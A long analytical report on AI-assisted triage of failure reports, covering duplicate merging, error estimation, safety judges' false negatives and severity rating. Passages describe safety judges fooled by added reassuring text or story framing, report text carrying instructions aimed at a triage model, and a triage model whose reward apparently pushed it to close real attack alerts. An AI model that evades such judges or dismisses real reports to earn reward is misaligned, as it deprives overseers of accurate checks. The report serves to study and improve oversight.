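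Grouping reports by the component labeled as responsible can also split one failure into several. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 25 runs in which a content filter blocked a request and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's labels attribute the failure to the coordinating agent in 4 of these runs and to other agents in 21. Grouping by those labels would separate reports of the same failure and send them to the wrong people.

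Wrong matches do more damage when a system chains them together. If report A matches B and B matches C, a simple system puts all three in one group, even if A and C have little in common. When Huang, Ma and colleagues removed a check on the overall similarity of each group, their 505 groups merged into 23, and one group contained 650 of the 961 failures. Agreement with a model's judgement of whether new failures fitted their groups fell only from 91.8% to 78.0%, so someone who saw only that score might think the grouping was tolerable.

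### Same failure, same fix

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines failure types by their remedy. Two incidents belong to the same type if the same mechanism would detect or prevent both, and to different types otherwise. The mechanism has to be specific enough that two engineers would build much the same thing from its description, so "be more careful" doesn't count. By this definition, the pharmacist's and the nurse's reports belong together, and the reports about the drug table are separate.

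The main difficulty is that nobody may know the fix when a report arrives. A model can propose a cause, but its explanation of a single failure is weak evidence. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested 119 such explanations by building new tasks that kept the supposed trigger and changed the rest. For 48 of the explanations, the failure did not recur in any of at least three new tasks, and for only 20 did it recur in two thirds or more of them. Some of the 48 may have been correct explanations of problems specific to one task. Still, a triage model that closes a report as a duplicate because it guessed the same cause for two failures may well be wrong.

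The definition also leaves room for judgement. Li and colleagues applied it to failed coding-agent sessions in two ways, counting only the main failure in each session. They got 538 types by clustering the vectors of model-written failure descriptions and 451 by having a model group the descriptions. When the model could list several failures per session, clustering produced 1,473 types. A failure report can also describe more than one problem, and merging it because of the main one can hide the others.

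### How merging makes a system look better tested

Wrong merges also distort estimates of how many failures remain undiscovered. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure is of an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of reports. If a developer has 200 failure reports, and 20 failure types appear in only one report each, that chance is roughly 20 in 200, or 10%. The method treats the next report like one of the existing 200, exactly 20 of which have a type that is missing from the other 199.

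Suppose the triage model wrongly merges 10 of those 20 reports into larger groups. Only 10 types still appear once, and the estimate falls to 5%. The system has the same faults, but it looks twice as well tested. Wrongly splitting a type has the opposite effect. It creates extra work but is usually the safer mistake.

The estimate assumes that reports are independent samples of what goes wrong, which is doubtful when a news story prompts fifty people to try the same trick. It is also imprecise, because with 200 observations a standard 95% upper confidence limit is about 36 percentage points above the estimate. The true figure behind the 10% estimate could therefore be as high as 46%.

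Li and colleagues use Good-Turing only for comparison. Their own method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It works like a bet against a claim, for example that at least 10% of sessions would reveal a new failure type. In a simplified version with the largest allowed bets, a gambler starts with $1. Each session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is good evidence that the claim is false. If no session reveals a new type, the gambler reaches $20 after 32 sessions.

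This method is also vulnerable to wrong merges. If the model files a new failure under an old type, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.1 instead of 0.1. In the simplified version, that mistake has the same effect as 25 extra sessions without a new type. The full method mixes many bet sizes and starting points, and in an experiment with real coding sessions it needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how the developer defines an unseen failure. The guarantee also doesn't account for severity, so a failure type rare enough to miss could still be catastrophic.

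### What platforms have measured

The platforms' own figures show that models save time, but they provide much less information about how often a new finding is wrongly merged into an old report. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, has an agent that suggests possible duplicates and leaves the decision to a person. According to *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* by Pearson and Russchen, the agent cut the median time for checking duplicates from 94 to 62 seconds. It suggested at least one duplicate for 92% of reports, with a "positive recommendation accuracy" of 80% to 95%. If this means the share of suggestions that reviewers accepted, they rejected between 5% and 20%, but the figure doesn't show how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

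Yogosha, another security platform, tested a private model on more than 300 old reports. The model labels each pair of reports as identical, similar or different, and a person decides what to do. The "similar" label is useful because the same flaw in two places may be one bug or two, depending on whether the places share code. The model detected that a duplicate existed in 100% of cases but picked the right original in only 40%, so merging reports automatically would have attached most duplicates to the wrong original. Yogosha also found mistakes in past human decisions and missing links between old duplicates, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct.

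The maintainers of Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, have tried model-assisted closure on a larger scale. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that they closed 1,462 reports in about three weeks, mostly with the help of an agent that researched each one for half an hour on average. They closed 278 of these as duplicates. Reporters had 14 days to get a report reopened, and only three of the 1,462 had been reopened by early September. This is encouraging, but 0.2% is a minimum for the error rate, because some of the reports were years old and their reporters may have stopped following them, and because the 14 days had not yet run out for the most recent closures.

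Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a more direct example because the reports concern an AI product. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) counted 10,069 reports closed with a duplicate label by mid-March 2026, about 38% of all closed reports. Claude itself researched and wrote the analysis, so its figures need some caution. A Claude model looked for duplicates of each new report. If it found any, an automated process closed the report three days later unless its author objected with a thumbs-down. Another process locked closed reports after seven days. If the fault persisted and a user filed it again, the model could match the new report to the locked one. Of 12 reports the analysis followed about disappearing session names and related problems, four had been closed as duplicates and none had a visible reply from staff, although Anthropic may have tracked the fault internally.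 Nobody has published how many of the 10,069 closures were mistakes.

### What drug safety learned

Drug regulators, who have dealt with duplicate reports of side effects for decades, define duplicates as reports of the same event in the same patient. Two patients who have the same reaction are separate cases, and both count as evidence about the drug. Merging in AI triage often confuses duplicates with separate cases that have the same cause. When one fault harms two users, it needs only one fix, but there are still two incidents.

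Removing true duplicates is useful because they inflate the counts that regulators use to spot dangerous drugs and can mislead the experts who review cases. Duplicates are also more common among serious reports. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.5% of reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, were duplicates, compared with 5% of reports of deaths and 11% of reports from published literature.

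But a method that works acceptably on average can fail badly for particular countries. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) compares VigiBase's established method with a new one. Both are statistical models, not language models. The old method gives more weight to matches on details that are rare worldwide, so two reports that mention an unusual drug look like the same case. Yet that drug may be routine in one country, especially during a campaign that treats many similar patients around the same time.

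| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Pairs flagged by the old method | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Correct in a sample of 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pairs flagged by the new method | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Correct in a sample of 15 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

Keeping one report from each group of suspected duplicates would have removed 30% of country A's reports under the old method and 1.5% under the new one. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. No one could have told from the old method's overall precision of 41% that it might be wrong about nearly every pair in some countries.

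The new method uses each country's own reporting rates for drugs and side effects, and no longer treats a shared country as evidence of a match. Its precision for drugs rose only to 54%, though it also found more of the true duplicates. A triage model could make a similar mistake with failure reports in a language that rarely appears in its data, by treating a shared language or local app as strong evidence of a match. No one seems to have measured this for AI failures, but checking merge rates by language would be an easy first step.

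### Safer ways to merge

The simplest protection is to link reports instead of deleting or closing them. Each report keeps its own text, rating and status, and a reviewer can undo a link without reconstructing anything. Uncertain cases can get a weaker kind of link. Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector* posts one notice for a strong match and a lighter "highly related" notice for reports that are close but distinct. Linking leaves more reports open, which merging was meant to avoid, but showing linked reports as one item on the reviewer's screen mostly solves this problem.

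To prevent chains, a system can require every report in a group to match every other, as Barrett and colleagues do. This requires more comparisons and will separate some reports of the same failure.

Each group of merged reports should have two counts, one of reports and one of separate incidents. Ten reports of ten injuries are more urgent than ten reports of one injury, even though both may need the same fix. The group's severity rating should match that of its most serious credible report and link to that report. Otherwise, a complaint that mentions a night in hospital can get the low rating given to the twelve milder complaints before it. Under this rule, one exaggerated report can move a whole group up the queue, so a person should check the report behind the rating.

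Reporters can catch some wrong merges if they get the chance. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a feature that shows reporters up to three possible matches while they write a report and lets them file it anyway. This works best for red-teamers, who often know what caused a failure. The pharmacist in Recife knows only that the dose was wrong, and might reasonably agree that another report about a wrong paracetamol dose describes the same failure. Anonymous reporters may never hear about a merge, and a platform can't always show people the earlier report, since it may describe an unfixed security flaw. Where only the first report of a bug earns a reward, reporters also have a reason to contest correct merges.

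Next.js has begun to let agents close the clearest cases without waiting for a maintainer. A second agent first looks for evidence that the report should stay open, and the project has started with a limit of 25 closures a week. Hernanz doesn't give an error rate for this arrangement, and the two agents may make the same mistakes. The project could measure how often they do by planting pairs of reports already known to be duplicates or distinct.

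The most reliable check is for the pipeline to rerun the steps from every linked report after the developer fixes the fault behind the group, and to reopen any report whose steps still fail. If the developer updates the drug table and the assistant still reads 2,5 ml as 25 ml, the pharmacist's report was in the wrong group. This check takes little work when reports include steps that software can repeat, but it can't begin until the repair is done. Until the developer updates the table, parents who type a decimal comma will keep getting the wrong dose.

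## Deciding whether a reported failure is real

After merging, triage still has to establish whether each remaining report is true. This usually means confirming that the reported model did what the reporter describes and that the behavior was wrong or harmful. If a triage model misjudges either point, it can close a genuine report as false.

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such a check. Elastic's system handles flaws in the company's own software, so its figures may not apply to reports about AI systems, though the difficulties Elastic had probably do.

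### How Elastic's system works

Outside researchers sent Elastic more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to triage a typical report. The system, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, does it for about $2, in eight stages:

1. Summarise the claim, including the product, version and impact.
2. Judge whether the behaviour is a security flaw or a feature working as designed.
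3. Judge whether a realistic attacker could exploit it, and would gain anything they don't already have.
4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether software can reproduce the flaw automatically.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking the reporter for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for wording borrowed from the reporter and for conflicts with past decisions on similar reports.

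A separate Claude process, the adversarial review, then assesses the original report before seeing the first analysis. It can agree with that analysis, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and gives a person both versions. Otherwise, if the analysis recommended reproduction, the system tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. A person makes the final decision on every report. Report text may contain instructions aimed at the triage model, and the main defence is to give that model no power to act.

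The model rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage, and these skip reproduction, which Elastic considers the decisive test. If the model wrongly rejects a genuine report, no test follows that could correct the mistake. A person still sees the report, but with the rejection attached.

The adversarial review may not help much with reports that the first analysis wrongly rejected. In Elastic's tests, it caught problems in about 15% of cases. Elastic's examples are inflated severity scores, features mistaken for flaws, and severity ratings copied from the reporter, all of which make the reported issue seem more serious than it is. Elastic gives no example of the review reversing a wrong rejection.

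### What 85% agreement can hide

On 764 past reports, the system agreed with human decisions 85% of the time. Elastic had tuned it on a sample of 300 reports by running the model, examining every error, adding rules and running it again. Five rounds raised accuracy on the sample from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%; Elastic doesn't publish recall. Some of this improvement may come from rules that fit those 300 reports better than they fit others.

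When Elastic ran the system on all 3,317 reports in its archive, it found failures that had not shown up in the sample. The system had become too strict about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers through a trusted web page, and was rejecting genuine reports of it. Elastic added examples from past reports and adjusted the thresholds for individual categories. The model also gave less weight to existing rules as new ones were added, so a rule that fixes one type of failure can make another worse. Elastic reorganised the rules to address this.

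A hypothetical example shows how a good average can hide such a problem. Of 1,000 reports, 950 concern common failures and 50 concern a rare type. The model agrees with careful human reviewers on 87% of the reports of common failures and 47% of the reports of the rare type, slightly less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Overall agreement is still 0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 47%, or 85%.

A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of the rare reports. The model would be wrong on about eight of them, compared with two if it handled them as well as the others. Those six extra errors would lower overall agreement by two percentage points, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance. Someone who counted errors by type might notice the problem. But if the 50 rare reports belonged to ten different types, the sample would contain only one or two of each, so counting by type wouldn't help.

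A team that tunes for overall agreement has little reason to improve agreement on the rare type. Raising it from 47% to 87% adds two points to the total, the same gain as raising agreement on the common types from 87% to 89%.

The 85% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 764 reports humans had rejected, since a model that rejected every report might score nearly as well. Some of the human decisions were presumably wrong, and repeating those mistakes raises the model's score. HackerOne's AI screens new reports before they reach Elastic's system, and the 85% doesn't cover the reports that HackerOne's AI filters out.

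Elastic's system can't identify the remaining 15% of reports in advance, although Elastic writes that these ambiguous and novel reports go straight to the people best equipped to assess them. Elastic found the disagreements afterwards by comparing verdicts, and the model may have been confident about many of them. The adversarial review also catches problems in about 15% of cases, but Elastic hasn't shown that these are the same cases. Elastic is now collecting figures on new reports, which it agrees matter more than the retrospective test.

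### When past acceptance rates mislead

Elastic says the change that most improved accuracy was telling the model how often humans had accepted reports in each category. Acceptance rates range from below 10% in some categories to above 50% in others. The model requires stronger evidence for reports in categories with low rates, but doesn't reject them automatically.

An acceptance rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that a report is genuine. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a genuine report as in a false one multiplies those odds by 10, to 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. In a category with a 50% acceptance rate, the same evidence raises the odds from even to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A system that accepts reports with a probability above 50% would reject the first report and accept the second, although the evidence is equally good. To reach 91%, the first report would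 need evidence that multiplies the odds by 190.

This reasoning is sound if the rate reflects how often such reports are true. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports that Elastic receives, for example, describe flooding a service with thousands of requests, which its programme excludes. Other reports reveal product source code that is already public. A model that ignored this history would waste a lot of reviewers' time.

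But an acceptance rate records reviewers' decisions, which may have been wrong. Suppose reviewers rejected half of the genuine reports in the category with a 5% acceptance rate. Then 10% of the reports in that category are genuine, and the same evidence gives the new report a 53% probability of being genuine instead of 34%. The earlier mistakes are therefore enough to get a report rejected when it is more likely genuine than not.

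A rate can also be out of date. Suppose users of an office assistant have often complained that it emailed people without permission, and they were always wrong because it had no access to email. If the developer then connects it to email, the acceptance rate will still be zero when the first true complaint arrives. New failure types have no rate, so the model has to use the rate for a similar category. It might file the pharmacist's report about the decimal comma under typing errors by users, a category reviewers almost always reject.

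Counting the same past decisions twice would make this worse. Elastic's system consults them in its triage rules, its eighth stage and its adversarial review. If a model applied the 5% rate twice, it would give the report with the tenfold evidence only about a 3% chance of being real. Models rarely write out such a calculation, so the mistake would be hard to spot.

Elastic doesn't yet feed new decisions back into its rules, but it plans to. This will gradually correct wrong rates if reviewers judge the reports independently. But if they mostly confirm the model's rejections, each wrong rejection will lower the recorded rate of real failures and make another wrong rejection more likely. It is safer to calculate the rates only from reports that people judged without seeing the model's verdict. A developer could also use the rates only to decide which reports people read first, not which ones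 to close, though this leaves people with more reports to read.

### How framing changes the verdict

In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the reporter's language without checking the claims behind it. Elastic considers this the biggest source of wrong verdicts by both people and models. The system now checks for this error twice, for example by testing whether the severity score matches the one the reporter claimed.

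Bug bounty reporters earn more for serious flaws, so it makes sense to check their reports for exaggeration. Many people who report AI failures have no such incentive, and some play down what they saw, like the teacher in Culiacán who wrote that she didn't know whether her student meant his threat. A model that adopts her uncertainty will downgrade her report, and a check for exaggeration won't catch the error. It would be better to check whether the verdict would change if the reporter had described the same facts more forcefully.

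The developer's prompt can also bias the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested three kinds of bias in models that look for vulnerabilities in code, and framing had the strongest effect. When the prompt stressed the benefit of passing code as safe, such as keeping a software pipeline moving, the models found fewer vulnerabilities and missed even some that are normally easy to spot. Warning them about the consequences of missing a vulnerability changed little. A triage prompt that mentions overworked reviewers or large numbers of junk reports might have a similar effect on how the model judges failure reports. A developer can test this by removing that sentence and running the same reports again.

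### How often safety judges miss harmful answers

Many failure reports depend on whether a quoted answer is harmful. Red-teamers often leave this decision to a safety judge, usually a model that classifies other models' answers as safe or harmful. Several research teams have compared such judges' classifications with human labels. The main measure is the false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that a judge classifies as safe.

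Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given to red-team prompts. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the answers harmful. These are five of the eight:

| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed | False negative rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 6% | 20 |
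| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 15% | 27 |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | 9 | 19% | 8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 44% | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 73% | 45 |

A plain search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed fewer harmful answers than two purpose-built classifiers. Many of the classifiers' misses involved misinformation. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for it. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers from one model, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

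Some of these misses reflect a different definition of harm, and another annotator might have labelled some answers differently. But a triage team that uses a ready-made judge also adopts its definition of harm, and may close reports about harms it leaves out.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between types of harm. They added short passages to 300 harmful answers to make them sound safer, without changing the answers. The most effective passage changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". It changed 46% of them for disinformation and 44% for sexual content, but none for malware and hacking. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to a different passage, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts, including 35% on privacy, 33% on disinformation and none on malware. Harmful code seems easier to recognise than harmful prose, even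 with these passages added.

Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of these errors were systematic. When Zhou and colleagues instead told the model to ignore tone and grade only the content, the rate fell to 1.7%. Their first prompt had already told it to judge content rather than tone, so developers can't assume a sensible instruction works without testing it. Another judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was almost unaffected by tone even with the first prompt. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, 2026) recommends testing judges with different models, prompt wordings and prompt languages.

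The style of the answer itself can matter as well. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but some of the judges did not. Their false negative rates were:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
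| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Each answer accounts for two percentage points, so only the larger differences mean much. The increase for stories is a concern for reports about role-playing chatbots, because these chatbots' harmful answers are often part of a story.

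Disguising a harmful request also lowers recall. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese answers, mostly to prompts that disguised a harmful request. None of the judges had both the highest recall and the fewest false alarms, and two of the disguises lowered recall in all seven. Models produced the reference labels and experts checked only samples, so the exact rates are less certain.

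A judge's overall agreement with humans doesn't show whether it tends to miss failures or raise false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with humans on 93% of 200 answers, and its errors made the tested models look safer than they were. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge agreed with humans on 90.8% of 500 answers. It missed only 3 harmful answers but raised 43 false alarms, because it reacted to dangerous topics even when the answer was safe.

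Published false negative rates need checking too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a rate of 9.6%, but it divides the 26 harmful answers its judge missed by all 270 answers in the sample, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

### Why a second judge may not help

Many systems save money by having a cheap judge read everything and sending only its uncertain verdicts to a stronger model. This fails when the cheap judge is confidently wrong. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge called Jev on 267 harmful answers. It confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%), so those 30 would never have been sent to the stronger model.

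Other judges tend to miss the same answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed only three or four. Lee and colleagues also took ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed and had other language models judge them, including the most capable models of the time. No model caught more than one. The ten answers came from a model trained to satisfy Jev, so they were probably harder to judge than usual, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a stronger model to catch the first judge's mistakes.

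A stricter confidence threshold reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but it sent 63% of all answers to the stronger model, up from 19%, which removes much of the saving. When Jev's maker released a new version, the number of confident misses went from 30 to 29. Repeating the tests cost only 14 cents, so they should be run after every update.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found similar overlap among four older judges. People labelled 6,642 red-team answers that another judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, the four judges did little better than chance. For some requests, they were nearly unanimous but wrong. Because the set includes only flagged answers, it can't show how many harmful answers the judges miss overall.

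Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. A person who read only the 112 answers on which Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators disagreed would have seen 39 of the 48 answers labelled harmful (81%). But those evaluators were very different from one another. Elastic uses Claude for both the analysis and the adversarial review, so the two steps are more likely to share mistakes.

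### How training and prompts shift the errors

A developer might try to improve a triage model by rewarding it for correct verdicts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, did this with a small model that triages security alerts in a simulated company network. The training made the model more likely to close alerts of every kind, including real attacks. Before training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types that the training didn't cover. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. In another run, where the training covered all the attack types, wrongful closures fell from 27% to 16%.

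The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for passing it to a person. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and earned half a point for passing it on. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and passing it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more when *p* is below 40%. A triage model with this reward would earn more on average by closing a report to which it assigns a 39% probability of being real. Canale couldn't confirm that the model had learned to close alerts on this basis, and a much larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

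Models can also find faults where there are none. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 programs, half correct and half faulty, and asked whether each program met its requirements. On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it could answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 26% to 36%. Both models also accepted fewer faulty programs, so the longer prompt mainly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. In nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections, the models claimed a logic error that didn't exist, and in another 14% they invented a requirement.

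These models are no longer the best available, and they couldn't run the programs. But many developers ask triage models to explain their verdicts, which could cause two kinds of error. The model may confirm a false report if it looks for faults in the reported model's answer, or reject a genuine one if it looks for faults in the report, perhaps because the report lacks evidence that the form never requested. Developers should measure both kinds of error again whenever they change the prompt.

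### Requiring proof before closing a report

Splunk, another software company, has a stricter rule for rejections. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a system that can't mark a report as false just because the report lacks convincing evidence. To close a report as a duplicate, the system must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. To classify a behaviour as intended, it must find support in the documentation, source code, configuration or a test. If the proof is missing or contradictory, the report stays open as incomplete.

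Nitu is wary of accuracy figures and asks what "99% confidence" would measure, since it could mean agreement with a reviewer, correct verdicts on a test set or the model's rating of its own answer. Nitu corrected wrong verdicts over two months and hundreds of test runs, until the earlier patterns of error stopped appearing, but doesn't publish an error rate. A drawback of the rule is that people have to deal with every incomplete report. Elastic might find it hard to reject 70% of its reports at the first stage under this rule.

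Being unable to reproduce a reported AI failure is weak evidence that the report is false, because the same prompt can produce different answers each time. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 5% of identical requests, ten attempts will all miss it 60% of the time, and a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer may also have changed the model since the report, so a real failure may no longer be reproducible.

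If a pipeline can't reproduce a reported failure, it should record the report as "not reproduced", along with the number of attempts, the model version and the exact input, because a difference as small as a decimal comma in the input can hide the failure.

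## Rating how serious a failure is

Reports that pass the earlier steps get a severity rating, which decides how soon a person looks at them. If a report is rated too low, the mistake is easy to overlook because the report is still open. But it sits low in the queue, and if reports arrive faster than people can clear them, nobody may ever reach it.

The software industry rates flaws with a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. AI failures have no equally accepted scale. When Anthropic proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, it noted that no agreed framework existed. Researchers therefore usually test a model's ratings against the opinions of a few people, who often disagree with each other.

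### The MIT pilot

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the most direct test on AI failures, a small pilot. MIT took ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports and classified each incident by severity of harm (with separate ratings for ten types of harm), risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, risk domain and subdomain. They then resolved their disagreements, and MIT compared eight models' classifications with the resulting consensus.

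For severity and EU risk level, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 on severity. On EU risk level, four of the eight models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Across all the models and prompts tested, 57% of the wrong EU risk ratings were too low and 43% were too high.

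MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their EU ratings, especially the ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all the clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human agreement on all five classifications. MIT concluded that models are about as accurate as the human baseline and are a viable way to scale up the tracker.

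The pilot is too weak to support that conclusion. With ten incidents, changing one classification moves the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points, as MIT points out. MIT also tuned and scored the prompt on the same ten incidents. Suppose that six prompts each have a 60% chance of getting any given incident right. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one prompt gets eight or more of the ten right. Real prompts share many errors, which lowers that chance, but picking the best of several prompts by their scores still tends to overstate how accurate the chosen one is.

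Opus 4.6 had a further advantage, because it wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models' answers differed from the humans'. Instructions in its own words may also suit it better than they suit other models. It was already one of the two strongest models before the revision, so having written the clarifications probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The human baseline is also easier to beat than it looks. It measures how well two individual reviewers agree with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with a consensus, which should contain fewer mistakes than either individual's ratings. If each reviewer's rating is the truth plus an independent error, two reviewers who agree with each other at 0.31 each agree with the truth at about 0.47. A model that scored 0.31 against a perfect consensus would then be a worse rater than either reviewer.

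The 57% figure is weak evidence of downgrading. All the errors come from the same ten incidents, so a few awkward cases could account for the difference. MIT sees no strong bias in either direction. EU risk level also describes the legal category of an AI system, not how badly somebody was hurt. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance, which should answer most of these objections.

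### What weighted kappa hides

Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. It then compares the average penalty with the one that would result from pairing the two raters' ratings at random:

kappa = 1 − (average penalty ÷ average penalty under random pairing)

A model can underrate 60% of critical reports and still score high on quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes each error by the square of its distance from the correct rating. In a constructed set of 100 reports, 10 are critical, 30 major, 40 moderate and 20 minor. A model rates six of the critical reports as major and gets everything else right, so its average penalty is 6 × 1² ÷ 100, or 0.06. Pairing its ratings with the correct ones at random would give an average penalty of 1.476,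 so kappa is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 1.476, or about 0.96. On the scale that MIT uses to interpret kappa, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

| What the model gets wrong | Weighted kappa | Critical reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rates 6 critical reports as major | 0.96 | 60% |
| Rates 6 moderate reports as major | 0.96 | 0% |
| Rates all 10 critical reports as major | 0.93 | 100% |

The last model never uses the top rating at all and still scores 0.93.

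The problem gets worse as critical reports get rarer. If they make up 1% of the reports instead of 10%, with the other levels in the same proportions, a model that misses 60% of them scores 0.99. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the general point that weighted kappa can change with how common each level is, even if the rater behaves the same way.

Other overall figures can make a model look safer than it is on the most serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 questions about breathing problems and had physicians judge the urgency of the advice. Overall, the advice was not urgent enough in 4.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, the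 rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. A triage team should therefore always check recall for the most serious level alongside kappa.

### Small models miss many critical bugs

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) measured this recall for three models trained on up to 16,000 labelled bug reports. The test set was 2,000 reports about Eclipse, a set of programming tools, with roughly equal numbers of critical, major, minor and trivial bugs. Llama 3 8B missed 64% of the critical reports, Qwen 2.5 7B missed 31%, and CodeBERT, a much smaller text classifier, missed 53%. Qwen had the best recall, but it also wrongly rated 242 of the 505 major reports as critical.

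Most misses were by one level. Llama 3 rated 293 of the 318 critical reports it missed as major, so people who read everything it rated major or critical would see 95% of the critical reports. But they would have to read 57% of all reports in the test, and an estimated 74% with Eclipse's actual mix of the four levels. With CodeBERT, they would see 84% of the critical reports and have to read an estimated 62% of all reports.

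The labels are noisy, so some of the ratings counted as wrong may be correct. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of the duplicate reports in Eclipse and two other projects had different severity labels. The models are also small enough to run on a laptop and are built on systems from 2024 or earlier. A team that can't send confidential reports to an outside company might use something similar, but the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would perform.

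### Frontier models tend to overrate software flaws

The largest comparison for frontier models, the most capable ones available, comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude to find flaws in open-source software. Claude rates each flaw it finds, and outside security firms then try to reproduce some of them and give their own ratings. By November 2026, the comparison published by Anthropic (2026) covered 1,868 flaws:

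| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

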